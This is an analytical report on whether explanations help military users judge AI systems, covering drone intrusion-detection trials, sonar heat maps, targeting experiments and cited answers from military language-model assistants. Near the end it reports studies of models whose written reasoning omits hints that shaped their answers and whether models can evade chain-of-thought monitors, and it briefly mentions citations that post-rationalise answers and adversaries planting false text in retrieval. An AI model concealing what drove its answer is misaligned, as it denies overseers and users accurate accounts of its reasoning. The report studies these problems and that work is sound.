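In trials that use military tasks, explanations have often made people more willing to trust or follow a system, but there is much less evidence that they help people reject wrong advice. One of the clearest gains came from a step-by-step procedure for reviewing a system's decisions rather than a better display. Several of the trials recruited students, gamers or technical specialists, so the results may not hold for people who would use such systems on operations.

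### The same evidence in two interfaces

Drones depend on radio links, which an attacker can flood with traffic or use to send false or replayed messages. An intrusion detection system monitors network traffic and flight data for signs of an attack and alerts the operator. She may lose the drone by ignoring a true alert or abandon a mission unnecessarily by believing a false one.

Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, compared two ways of explaining these alerts. Their detector combines many small decision trees and classified 81% of its test samples correctly. It is not a deep network, but the explanations treat it much as they would treat one. Both interfaces draw on the same four kinds of evidence:

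- a chart of how the probability of an attack generally changes as one measurement rises or falls
- SHAP values, which divide the credit for one verdict among the measurements
- a counterfactual explanation of the verdict
- a what-if tool, in which the user changes a measurement and sees the new verdict.

The dashboard shows the evidence in separate panels. In the conversational interface, the user types a question, and a language model (Llama 3.1) chooses the relevant tool, runs it and summarises the result in a few sentences.

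Nguyen and colleagues recruited 57 people who had experience with AI or machine learning, none of whom was a serving drone operator. Participants were split equally among the two interfaces and a control group that saw only the detector's verdicts. Everyone judged the same 20 alerts, and the researchers logged their decisions before and after they used the interface. The detector was right about 14 of the alerts. Its stated confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy, since some wrong verdicts came with high confidence and some correct ones with low confidence.

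| Average result | Verdict only | Dashboard | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the detector | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| RAIR (initial errors that correct advice repaired) | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| RSR (correct first judgements that survived wrong advice) | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Accuracy | 62% | 74% | 71% |

People rated the conversational interface slightly higher than the dashboard for their understanding of the detector (3.78 against 3.68), the usefulness of its explanations (4.10 against 3.90) and trust (4.23 against 4.20). But they were slightly less accurate with it, and when the detector was wrong, they kept only 11% of their initially correct judgements on average.

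The gains in accuracy look smaller when compared with accepting every verdict from the detector, which would have been right for 14 of the 20 alerts, or 70%. The conversational group beat that by one percentage point and the dashboard group by four, while the control group scored below it.

If participants could only accept or reject each verdict, the averages imply that the control group accepted about 76% of the correct verdicts and both explanation groups about 93%. The control and dashboard groups accepted about 70% of the wrong verdicts, and the conversational group about 80%. So the explanations helped people recognise correct verdicts, but neither interface helped them reject wrong ones. By this calculation, the dashboard did less harm than its RSR suggests. RSR covers only the wrong verdicts that a user had first judged correctly, which may be very few of the six, so individual scores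 can vary greatly.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the reported results suggest. Nguyen and colleagues used a Kruskal-Wallis test, which checks for any difference among several groups, and report a statistic of 38.26 for RSR. The averages and standard deviations they give would produce only about 10 for 57 independent people, so they may have counted several measurements from each person as if they came from different people. A value of 10 would still be significant (p of about 0.007), but the corresponding value for RAIR, about 1.4, would not. They report no direct test between the dashboard and the conversation. With 19 people in each group, the difference in RSR between these two interfaces could easily be due to chance (p of about 0.15).

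Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a fluent summary makes uncertainty less noticeable, whereas a dashboard full of raw data encourages people to inspect the data. This is plausible, but they did not test it. They also recommend making it harder for operators to agree quickly when the detector's confidence is low, for example by asking them to match the claim to a trend in one of the charts. That would not help when the detector is wrong but highly confident, and the researchers had deliberately included such mistakes among the 20 alerts.

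The conversational interface can also introduce mistakes of its own, because the language model might misdescribe the evidence. Nguyen and colleagues designed a faithfulness test for the SHAP values. It replaces the *k* measurements with the most credit by values drawn from the training data, and records how far the probability of the original verdict falls:

$$\Delta_k = p(\text{original data}) - \text{average } p(\text{top } k \text{ replaced}), \qquad \text{score} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\Delta_k$$

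If the probability starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3 as more measurements change, the score is 0.46. Replacing five randomly chosen measurements might also lower the probability, so the score means little without that comparison. More importantly, the test covers the SHAP values but not the sentences the language model writes about them, which are what the user reads.

### Heat maps on sonar images

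Navies search for mines with sonar, and an operator decides whether each suspicious object on the seabed is a mine or something harmless, such as a rock. Synthetic aperture sonar combines echoes from successive positions into one detailed image. *AI Explainability and Acceptance* (2024), a study of mine hunting, reports that automatic recognition performs nearly as well as human experts on such images, but that naval users still hardly accept it. The study tested whether heat maps would help.

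Researchers first compared the maps that several explanation methods produced for deep networks that classify sonar images. They then had operators classify images with different levels of help, from none to automatic recognition with a heat map. *A Deep SAS ATR explainability framework assessment*, an earlier account of the research, lists the measures as the probability of correct classification, the probability of a false alarm, the time taken and the operators' opinions.

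The heat maps did not improve classification, and they made operators slower. Even so, half of the operators thought the maps had some use, so a survey of opinions alone could have supported adding them. If a map added five seconds to each decision, an operator with 1,000 objects to classify would need an extra 83 minutes. That delay might be acceptable if the maps helped operators find more mines.

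Heat maps may be especially unsuited to sonar images. An object on the seabed usually appears as a bright echo with a dark shadow behind it, where little or no sound reached the bottom. Trained operators already look at both, and rocks also produce both. Müller's objection to saliency maps therefore applies here, because the operator needs to know why the network classified a shadow as a mine's, not just which part of the image it used.

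*On Object Detection and Explainability with Sonar Imagery* argues that the visual quality of sonar images is crucial to explaining detections. It also describes the opposing view that enhancing raw images can remove real data and introduce false information. A designer could have the network process the raw image and show the operator an enhanced one, but the highlight explaining the detection would then appear on an image the network had never processed.

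### Aids that show their working

Explanations have worked better when a decision aid weighs a few named factors and can display the calculation. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, participants had to choose the best uninhabited vehicle for a mission by considering the vehicles' capabilities (such as fuel consumption), the importance of each capability and the effect of the environment. An automated aid recommended a vehicle as Plan A and was right 75% of the time. Participants could accept that plan or choose Plan B.

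The less transparent display showed how the aid judged the importance of each capability, and the more transparent one also showed how the aid had made its calculations. The researchers consulted Australian Defence about the designs. People used the aid more accurately with the more transparent display, but information about the aid's confidence did not make their use more accurate.

Showing users the calculation might be more useful than showing them a confidence figure. In an invented example, an aid weights fuel economy at 60% and speed at 40%. Vehicle A scores 8 for economy and 4 for speed, a total of 6.4. Vehicle B scores 5 and 8, a total of 6.2, so the aid recommends A. However, a headwind on A's route should reduce its economy score to 7 and its total to 5.8, which makes B the better choice. A user can notice that the aid left out the wind if it shows the calculation, but not if it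 shows only "Plan A, 80% confident".

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* used a similar task but left out the least transparent display because it had consistently produced poor outcomes in earlier studies. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues, which found that transparency led to a large improvement in accuracy and a medium one in speed. It also made people depend more on the automation, which again shows the tendency to follow advice.

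These findings do not carry over easily to deep networks. The vehicle aid can show its real calculation because it uses only a few weights and scores, which a person can check. A heat map leaves most of a network's computation hidden. This may be why heat maps slowed the sonar operators, while transparency tends to make people faster in this research.

### Reviewing a game-playing agent like an Army exercise

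Oregon State University, one of the teams in DARPA's programme, studied how people judge a system that makes a series of decisions. Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) summarise the work in *From “No Clear Winner” to an Effective XAI Process*. The team used agents trained by reinforcement learning, meaning they learned by trial and error which actions bring the most reward.

In the first study, 124 people watched an agent play a simple strategy game in which it chose which of four areas its tank would attack. One group saw no explanations, another saw saliency maps, a third saw bars showing the kinds of reward the agent expected from each choice, and a fourth saw both maps and bars. Participants tried to predict each of 14 decisions before seeing it, and described how the agent worked at the end of the two-hour session.

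Only the group that saw both kinds of explanation described the agent significantly better than the group that saw none. For predictions, the reward bars were more useful than the maps, but every group's success varied widely from one decision to the next. There was no evidence that any group improved with practice. Dodge and colleagues concluded that no format was clearly best. If a military buyer tested two interfaces in only a few situations, the choice of situations might therefore determine which interface did better.

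The researchers next built an agent for a custom game in StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game. The agent predicts the result of each possible action and searches through these predictions before it acts. Its explanation is a simplified diagram of that search. The diagram includes the agent's forecast of the next state of the game, which users can compare with what happens. One participant found a mistake this way and noted, "Prediction of marines was wrong."

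In a study of 22 students, those who saw the diagram made 48 comments that used the explanation to discuss the agent's reasoning, compared with 20 from those who saw an agent without such forecasts. This shows that people used the diagram, but not that their comments were correct. The diagram also gave them more to comment on.

Participants still had to work out for themselves how to investigate the agent, so the researchers adapted the after-action review, a debriefing procedure that the US Army devised in the 1970s. In the Army's version, a leader asks soldiers what was supposed to happen, what happened, why, and how to improve. *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) describes a version for one person reviewing an AI agent. After learning the rules and the agent's objectives, the reviewer repeats four steps.

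| The Army's question | What the reviewer of the agent does |
|---|---|
| What was supposed to happen? | Predicts the next three rounds before watching them |
| What happened? | Watches the rounds and describes them |
| Why did it happen? | Gives their own reasons, then studies the agent's explanation |
| How can it improve? | Suggests changes and says whether they would let the agent make such decisions for them |

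Mai and colleagues tried the procedure with 11 students who knew strategy games but had taken no classes in AI. The students reviewed every third decision in a game with 22 decisions, as well as the last one. The eight reviews could take as long as five to seven minutes each, or 40 to 56 minutes in total.

Dodge and colleagues describe a later experiment that tested whether the procedure worked. Experienced players of strategy games looked for ten flaws in the agent's reasoning. All of them had the same explanations, but only some followed the review procedure. Those who did filed an average of 13.2 problem reports, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found significantly more of the ten flaws, and a significantly larger share of their reports described real flaws. The second result matters because reporting anything suspicious would also uncover more flaws, but with more false alarms.

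Both groups had the explanations, so the experiment shows the value of the procedure but not of the diagram. A group that followed the procedure without explanations would have shown how much the diagram contributed. The researchers believe that asking people to predict the agent's action first discouraged them from passively going along with the agent, but they did not test this step separately. A commander also has to decide which missions to give the agent, and the reported gains in finding flaws do not measure those decisions.

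The procedure suits the post-mission review that DARPA envisioned for its autonomy operator. It is too slow to use during an attack, and if a system makes thousands of decisions, reviewers would have to select a sample of them. Mai and colleagues also designed the procedure for one reviewer, whereas the Army's version draws out different views from a group. A military unit could restore the group discussion, which might reveal disagreements about the agent.

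### Greater trust without better predictions

Charles River Analytics tested its interface on the civilian task of detecting pedestrians. The company's *How to Trust AI on the Battlefield* lists the project, called CAMEL, as part of DARPA's programme. The interface uses a model of cause and effect to describe an image classifier's output, and presents the explanation as a narrative with several kinds of illustration.

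*Evaluation of an AI System Explanation Interface* (Tittle, Niehaus and colleagues, 2019) tested an explanation interface on 22 people. The interface increased their trust in the system and acceptance of it, but they did not become better at predicting its output. A study this small could have missed a modest improvement in prediction. Even so, greater trust is a poor basis for relying on a system if users are no better at predicting what it will do, especially when lives are at stake.

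The pedestrian result could change in either direction with a military task. Almost anyone can recognise a pedestrian and so check the classifier's answer, but checking whether a sonar contact is a mine takes training. A specialist has that training but may need the explanation less. The result is therefore not evidence about military use, even though the study had defence funding. The mine-hunting study did, however, find a similar gap between what people thought of an explanation and how much it helped them.

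### Military personnel are not always too trusting

The largest experiments with military participants concern targeting. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, reports two experiments on how a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting affected the decisions of 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026).

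The researchers found strong evidence of algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice, particularly when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage. This contrasts with widespread fears of automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine. Features that explained the recommendations reduced algorithm aversion and, the researchers say, led to more thoughtful evaluation of the advice.

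Less aversion to advice is an improvement only if the advice deserves to be followed. Suppose nine out of ten recommended targets are genuine. On this simplified view, approving a strike is better only if a wrong strike is less than nine times as bad as a missed target. As the danger to civilians grows, an officer has good reason to demand more evidence before approving. An explanation that makes her more willing to approve could then do harm, even if it answers her questions. To find out whether it does, a trial would need to include recommendations known to be wrong and report how often people reject them with and without explanations.

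The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* reached a related conclusion from simulations in which participants made decisions about using lethal force. It suggests that people may not always consider what a decision aid tells them, though researchers often assume they will. If people ignore the whole system, its explanations cannot improve their decisions.

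Military training may also change how people use advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The experiment bears on whether researchers can use civilians as stand-ins for soldiers, but it did not test explanations because the system only gave advice.

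The cadets showed better-calibrated trust in the algorithm than the public did. Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' military education and exposure to AI may explain this, but say they cannot prove it. The cadets also all attended one American academy, whereas the public sample was international. Of the 529 cadets invited, 44.6% completed the survey for a small amount of course credit, and those interested in AI may have been more likely to take part. Most of the cadets had probably never had to identify a target in combat.

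If the difference is real, studies of the public may exaggerate how often military users would follow wrong advice. But technical knowledge alone does little to prevent this, since the participants in the drone experiment all had experience with AI and still abandoned most of their correct judgements. A more accurate system could increase over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people over-relied on an aid more often when it was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The drone detector was wrong on about 30% of the selected alerts, and operators might check a system less if it failed only once a month.

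### Few trials resemble operations

The studies with the most military participants are not the ones that reveal most about explanations.

| Study | Participants | Did the system explain itself? | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | 57 people with AI experience | Yes, in two groups | Reviewing alerts after the event |
| *AI Explainability and Acceptance* | Operators | Yes, at one level of assistance | Classifying sonar images |
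| Dodge and colleagues, first study | 124 people | Yes, in three groups | Two-hour session with a game |
| Tittle and colleagues | 22 people | Yes | Classifying pedestrians |
| *Black Box Warfare* | 2,015 military personnel | With added features | Simulated targeting decisions |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | No, it only advised | Survey with a median length of 12 minutes for cadets |

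The pace of operations is particularly hard to reproduce in trials. Kahn and colleagues cite reports that, in the war against Iran, US Central Command used the Maven Smart System to bring information to commanders in minutes instead of hours or days. A Carnegie Endowment essay (2026) considers how such systems affect people's responses to recommendations and how they increase the scale and speed of attacks. These effects may reinforce each other, because an officer who receives more recommendations has less time to examine the reasons for each.

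People working to a deadline might stop reading explanations, which would reduce the explanations' influence, or they might be reassured just by seeing one, which would increase over-reliance. A doctoral project at Tilburg University, *From Transparency to Trust*, proposes an experiment on whether explanations of military object detection support justified trust or encourage over-reliance as the system's reliability changes. The experiment would address an important gap, but changing reliability is a different problem from lack of time.

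Apart from trials of language-model assistants with pilots, the mine-hunting study comes closest to testing an explanation of a deep network under working conditions. It used operators and realistic images, and it timed the operators but did not give them a deadline. If heat maps slow operators who are free to study them, operators in a hurry will probably fall behind or stop looking at the maps.

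## How do language-model assistants justify their answers to military users?

The question-answering systems with the most military users in 2026 work mainly with documents rather than sonar or drone images. A language model writes the answer, and the explanation is usually a link to a source or a few sentences of reasoning. A link is easier to check than a heat map because the user can read the passage and compare it with the answer. But the answer may not have come from that passage, and the document may be wrong.

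### Assistants in service

The largest language-model service for military users is GenAI.mil, a website for the US military's roughly three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The Pentagon, which now calls itself the War Department, launched it on 9 December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini (War Department, 2025). OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model joined it on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). All three are allowed to handle sensitive but unclassified data. Anthropic's Claude is absent because the Pentagon refused the contractual limits the company wanted on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous weapons. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) attributes that figure to a senior official.

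The department claimed at the launch that fetching documents and checking against Google Search would "ensure outputs are reliable". Yet Lopez (2025), in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*, reports that the site reminds users to double-check everything it gives them. Neither the launch announcement nor Lopez's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* mentions citations, though Lopez does point out that users can now get a second and third opinion. If Gemini and Grok disagree about a regulation, the user has reason to look it up. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both may have relied on the same outdated web page. Most of the early users who spoke to DefenseScoop, a trade news site, were unsure how far to trust the platform.

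The US Army is also testing VICTOR, which combines a discussion forum for soldiers with a chatbot. The Army's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026) describes synthesised answers that come with the most relevant resources. A first group of soldiers and civilians received the application in August 2026, and the Army was aiming for a general release in the autumn. According to an IBTimes UK report on a WIRED interview with Alex Miller, the Army's chief technology officer, the chatbot cites the forum threads it drew on, so a soldier can trace advice to the unit that gave it. NDTV's report on the interview adds that the system uses more than 500 data sources.

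*AI-powered chatbot helps streamline Army recruiting* (Dietz, 2026) describes Staff Sgt. Star, a chatbot that answers Army recruiters' questions from a selected set of regulations, policies and system references. It had about 12,000 authorised users in July 2026. Dietz does not mention any display of sources beside the answers.

France's Ministère des Armées is gradually giving its staff GenIAl.intradef, which answers questions, summarises documents and translates. The platform runs on the ministry's internal network. The ministry's data and AI centre developed it, according to the Bibliothèque des initiatives' *GenIAl.intradef*.

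### From a question to a cited answer

A language model on its own answers from patterns stored in its weights, which don't record the document each fact came from. Retrieval-augmented generation fetches documents first and has the model write an answer based on them, so it has sources to cite.

Dantas (2026), in *Offline Language-Based Support System for Tactical Decision-Making in Air Combat Operations*, describes a system of this kind called MATE. One of its test questions was "What are the main weaknesses of the Fighting Wing doctrine?" Fighting Wing is a way for two fighters to fly together, in which the wingman follows the leader and mainly protects him. The answer is somewhere in a long chapter of a tactics manual, and MATE looks for it as follows:

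1. A program splits the chapter into segments of 1,200 characters. Each segment repeats the last 250 characters of the one before, so any sentence of up to 250 characters appears whole in at least one segment.
2. A small network turns each segment into an embedding, a list of 384 numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists.
3. The same network turns the pilot's question into an embedding, and the program finds the five segments closest to it.
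4. The program joins those segments, closest first, up to a limit of 4,000 characters. It passes them to a language model with the question and an instruction to answer strictly from the chapter.

For a question embedding *q* and a segment embedding *d*, the measure of closeness is

$$\text{similarity}(q,d) = \frac{q \cdot d}{\lVert q \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert}$$

If each embedding had only two numbers, the question might be (0.6, 0.8), a segment on the wingman's difficulties (0.8, 0.6) and a segment on fuel (1, 0). The question's similarity would be 0.96 to the wingman segment and 0.6 to the fuel segment, so the wingman segment would come first.

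To add citations, the program typically numbers the segments before passing them to the model, which writes a number after each claim, and the interface turns the number into a link. MATE keeps a file that records which document each segment came from, but Dantas does not describe any display of sources in its interface. A second Brazilian system, by Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026), also stores the page number and instructs the model to name its sources.

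The model produces the citation number as it does the rest of its text, by predicting what should come next. This does not guarantee that the number refers to the passage that shaped the claim.

### When the right passage is missing

Three fighter pilots rated MATE's answers from 1 to 5. Every pilot gave the Fighting Wing answer a 3, whichever of three language models had written it. Dantas infers that the fault probably lay in the retrieved text, which was the same for all three models. The 4,000-character limit allows three full segments and about a third of a fourth, so the fifth never reaches the model. If that segment explained the main weakness, the answer would leave it out.

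The inference is reasonable, but the question itself might also be difficult for all three models. Giving them the right passage by hand would settle this.

Dantas and colleagues' second system is meant to reduce such misses by searching in two stages. It first collects the 20 closest segments by comparing embeddings. A second network then scores each segment by processing it together with the question, which is slower but allows a word-by-word comparison. The system discards low-scoring segments and keeps at most five. Military abbreviations may still cause trouble. An engineer on CamoGPT, a chatbot that hosts published models for the Army, told the U.S. Army's *ARMY INTELLIGENCE* that a model built for the Army would recognise Army acronyms much better.

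Citations don't show users which relevant passages an answer left out. A pilot who checks every link may find that each claim is correct and still not learn about a weakness described two pages later. Similarly, an officer who asks whether a unit may use a certain radio frequency could receive a correctly cited "yes" if the search missed the annex that restricts its use in border areas.

### When the passage doesn't support the claim

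Suppose the manual says that a wingman in Fighting Wing has little time to search for enemies. The model writes, "The wingman cannot search for enemies", and cites the page. The link works and the page is about the right subject, so a pilot who only glances at it may be satisfied. She has to compare the two sentences to notice the exaggeration.

A second model can do some of this checking, for example by judging whether the passage implies the claim. Dantas and colleagues plan to check automatically that an answer keeps to the retrieved text before the analyst sees it, but they have not built these checks yet. Such checks could also make mistakes, so a tick beside a citation would need testing like any other explanation.

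The second Brazilian system also cites pictures indirectly. It extracts any text from the diagrams in a manual and has a vision-language model write a caption for each one, which it indexes like ordinary text. If the caption misdescribes an antenna, the answer will repeat the error, and an automatic comparison with the caption would miss it. An analyst could catch the error by using the cited page number to find the original diagram.

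### When the passage supports the claim but did not produce it

The manual in MATE's test is Robert Shaw's *Fighter Combat* (1985). A language model may well have learned about Fighting Wing during training, from discussions of the book if not the book itself. It could answer from its weights and attach a retrieved passage that happens to agree. The citation would then be correct without faithfully explaining how the model produced the answer.

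A language-model assistant may cite a document that supports its answer even though it did not use that document to produce the answer. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness Is Not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. Up to 57% of the citations in their experiments were unfaithful, but the rate in a military assistant could be very different.

An assistant may cite a manual but answer from its weights. A pilot asking about the weaknesses of a formation may not care, as long as the manual supports the answer, but the difference matters when the manual changes. If a new edition reverses a rule, an assistant that has been answering from its weights may continue to give the old rule and cite the new page. A tester can check for this by editing a copy of the manual. If the tester changes a minimum distance from 300 metres to 700, an assistant that relies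 on the passage should answer 700.

### When the source is wrong or out of date

An answer faithful to a 1985 manual describes air combat as it was in 1985, so somebody has to keep the collection current. Dietz reports that when information in Staff Sgt. Star becomes outdated, a developer removes the document by hand, which works if the developer hears about the change in time. Dantas and colleagues' system reuses search results for up to an hour to save time, but clears them whenever somebody uploads or changes a manual, so an analyst should not receive passages from a withdrawn edition.

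This becomes harder as the collection gets wider. According to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*, some service members worried that GenAI.mil's default use of stored Google results would make its answers less dependable. VICTOR's forum has a different weakness, because a sergeant's advice on setting up a radio may be excellent in one place but useless where the terrain or the enemy's jamming differs. A link to the thread helps because the reader can see who wrote the advice and when.

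Official doctrine could also pick up errors from language models. DefenseScoop reports that the Army is training its doctrine writers to use approved AI tools. If a writer overlooked a detail the tool had invented, an assistant could later cite it from an official manual, and the citation would pass every check described so far.

In *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026) warn that retrieval creates a risk of an enemy planting false text. They recommend that the system not let text from less trusted sources change how it treats its own authenticated sources.

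### What three pilots and four analysts can show

MATE runs without an internet connection, since pilots may need it in places where none is available or allowed. Three Brazilian Air Force pilots, who had flown 933 hours on average, rated it. Three language models each answered the same five questions about the open manual, and the pilots judged the 15 answers.

| Question | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Mistral NeMo 12B |
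|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of flying as a pair | 4.67 | 4.00 | 4.67 |
| Advantages of Fighting Wing | 4.67 | 4.33 | 4.67 |
| Weaknesses of Fighting Wing | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| What a later doctrine, Double Attack, introduced | 3.33 | 4.00 | 4.67 |
| How Loose Deuce differs from Double Attack | 5.00 | 4.67 | 5.00 |
| Average | 4.13 | 4.00 | 4.40 |

These ratings are useful for finding faults. Three experienced pilots would probably notice a badly wrong answer about basic tactics, and their agreement on the third question pointed Dantas to the retrieval step. They also rated the relevance of the retrieved material at 3.67, lower than the 4.33 they gave for correct terminology.

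The scores can't establish which model is best, because Mistral's entire lead over Llama came from one question, on which the pilots gave it four more points in total. Dantas calls the results exploratory. The pilots also didn't have to use the answers for anything, so the study doesn't show whether they would catch a mistake in flight or during planning. They gave the system full marks for speed compared with searching the manual, but nobody timed them searching it.

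The second system helps image analysts identify radars, antennas and command posts. Analysts working by hand compare what they see in a reconnaissance picture with descriptions in a Brazilian Air Force manual. Dantas and colleagues gave four analysts a ten-question multiple-choice test on the manual's fundamentals and let them consult the manual. They then ran the system on the same test in two modes, one that required a justification of two to four lines for each answer and one that produced only a letter.

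| Who took the test | Correct out of 10 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Four analysts, average | 9.5 | 26.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B with justification | 8 | 20.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, letter only | 8 | 7.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B with justification | 8 | 38.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, letter only | 8 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with justification | 5 | 7.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, letter only | 7 | 0.5 |

Dantas and colleagues write in their abstract that the system "matches the human score (8/10)", but it matched only the lowest-scoring analyst. The other three answered every question correctly. The 7.1 minutes they highlight is the model's time without justifications, although they call justifications essential for auditing. With justifications, the same model took longer than the fastest analyst, who needed 15 minutes. Some of that delay came from running the model on a laptop with too little graphics memory.

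No analyst has yet used the system in a trial. The four analysts each wrote one reconnaissance report by hand and rated the workload, giving mental demand an average of 6.0 out of 7. In the planned second stage, they will write a report with the assistant, rate the workload again, and answer questionnaires about the assistant's usability, their trust in it and whether they intend to use it. Dantas and colleagues describe the protocol for this stage as ready.

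The protocol does not measure whether the assisted reports are more accurate, which is the most important question. The analysts will also have done the task by hand first, so a lighter workload the second time could be due to practice. Half of them could start with the assistant, to separate its effect from that of practice. Including a few deliberately wrong answers in its outputs would show whether the citations help analysts notice mistakes.

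### Requiring a source and a signature

Braga and colleagues propose requiring every recommendation to include traceable reasons. In their design for Brazil's navy, army and air force, a coordinating program divides a commander's request into smaller tasks and gives them to specialised AI agents, which can query databases and use other software. One agent might combine radar detections with intercepted signals to estimate a threat. It would have to present the chain of evidence with the estimate, so that the commander could decide for herself whether to accept it.

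A human must also approve any recommendation that could affect operational or weapon systems before it takes effect. The agents may suggest countermeasures but may not carry out an attack. For administrative work, such as comparing suppliers, they have more freedom to gather data and write reports.

Braga and colleagues have not built a prototype of their design, but they propose testing one in a simulated exercise. One measure would be traceability, the share of recommendations that come with a complete chain of evidence. This is easy to count, but a complete chain can still contain a citation that does not support its claim. Longer chains are more likely to contain one. If a recommendation depends on five claims, and each independently has a 95% chance of having a sound citation, the chance that all five citations are sound is about 77% (0.95 to the fifth power).

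They would also record how long people take to approve recommendations and how often they override them. Both figures are hard to interpret alone, because an officer who approves every recommendation in four seconds may have a very good system or may have stopped reading them.

### Do sources and contradictions make people more careful?

An approval gate is useful only if the reasons help the approver to reject bad recommendations. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Sunnie Kim, Jennifer Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how reasons affect reliance. They first watched people think aloud while using a language model to answer factual questions. The supporting explanation, any inconsistencies in it, and sources seemed to influence whether people accepted an answer. They then ran an experiment with 308 people to separate these effects.

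Explanations made people rely more on the model's answers, whether right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself.

This fits the drone experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, in which participants often agreed with a detector's mistakes when they were given fluent summaries. It also fits Park and colleagues' finding that people noticed contradictions in a model's reasoning much more often than missing steps. However, the participants in the 2025 experiment were not military personnel working to a deadline, and a soldier may take the presence of a link as proof.

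How much a citation link helps depends on how often users open it. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and reading the cited passage would expose 60 of the errors. If users open one link in five, regardless of whether the answer is right, they will catch about 12 errors. Showing the relevant sentence beside the claim should raise that number, because users can read it without opening a document.

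The finding about contradictions raises a problem for assistants that combine many sources into one answer. If two units have posted opposite advice about where to place an antenna, a well-written synthesis could hide the disagreement that would have warned the soldier to be careful. Showing both posts would make the answer less tidy, but the soldier would know that the advice was disputed. Designers can avoid hiding existing contradictions, though they should not add new ones to make people careful.

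### Does written reasoning reflect what produced the answer?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an interface can show this text as an explanation. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested how faithful this reasoning is. They asked models the same question with and without a hint, such as a remark pointing to one of the options. If the hint changed the answer, it had evidently influenced the model, so a faithful explanation should mention the hint.

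When a hint had affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Similarly, if an officer writes, "I think this is a missile launcher, but please check," an assistant might agree because of her remark but list only features of the vehicle as its reasons.

Both models date from early 2025, so the percentages don't describe the systems in use in late 2026. The result also depends on the task. In *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) argue that a model can use a simple hint without writing anything down, whereas a difficult problem may force it to work through the steps in text. When they made the task harder, the models wrote down much more of what they were doing. So written reasoning is probably a better guide to a long fuel calculation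 than to a quick judgement about a photograph. Even for the calculation, altering one of the written steps would be a useful check on whether the final figure depends on it.

In the Brazilian test, writing justifications may have made Llama's answers worse. It got five questions right when it had to justify its answers and seven when it gave only a letter. Dantas and colleagues suggest that an early mistake in the justification led the model to choose an option consistent with that mistake. If so, the justification helped produce the answer. The evidence is thin, because the difference is only two questions and the researchers also used a setting that made the model's wording more random when it wrote justifications.

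The user can check the claims in an assistant's reasoning even when that reasoning does not reflect how the model reached its answer. For example, if the assistant writes that a radar has a reflector six metres wide, the user can measure the reflector in the image.

### Citations and saliency maps as something to check

A citation and a saliency map both direct the user to evidence, but they support different checks.

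| | Citation | Saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| What the user sees | A passage of text | A highlighted part of an image |
| What she can check herself | Whether the passage supports the claim | Whether the highlight falls on something relevant |
| Error it can expose | An invented or exaggerated claim | Reliance on a shadow or the background |
| What it leaves out | Passages that the search missed | How the model interpreted the region |
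| Test of whether the answer depended on it | Change or remove the passage and ask again | Cover the region and ask again |

Citations are useful mainly because the cited text can explicitly contradict the answer. The same highlight on a vehicle could accompany the answer "tank", "lorry" or "decoy", but if the cited page gives a different number of wheels than the vehicle has, the user can rule out the identification. To make this comparison, she needs clearance to open the document and enough time to read it, but no access to the model.

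Saliency maps are better suited than a list of citations to exposing a model that identifies aircraft by their shadows. The model could cite a correct description of the aircraft while relying on the shadow, and the citations would not reveal this.

For image analysis, a useful interface might combine a citation with a marked region. When the assistant identifies a height-finder radar, it could show the manual's description of the reflector and outline the supposed reflector in the image. The outline might not show what the network used, and the passage might not have influenced the answer. But an analyst who knows what such a reflector looks like could compare the two and reject the identification if they didn't match.

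## Should a military system have to explain itself before it is used?

An interface that shows a manual's description beside the marked part of an image lets an analyst check one against the other. British military rules recommend interfaces that help users understand a system, but do not require an explanation of each output. The main American directive relies chiefly on testing, review by senior officials and human judgement. Whether the rules should go further depends partly on who would use the explanation. A heat map may help an engineer find a fault, but a commander who has to justify a strike needs evidence about the target.

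### British rules require understanding

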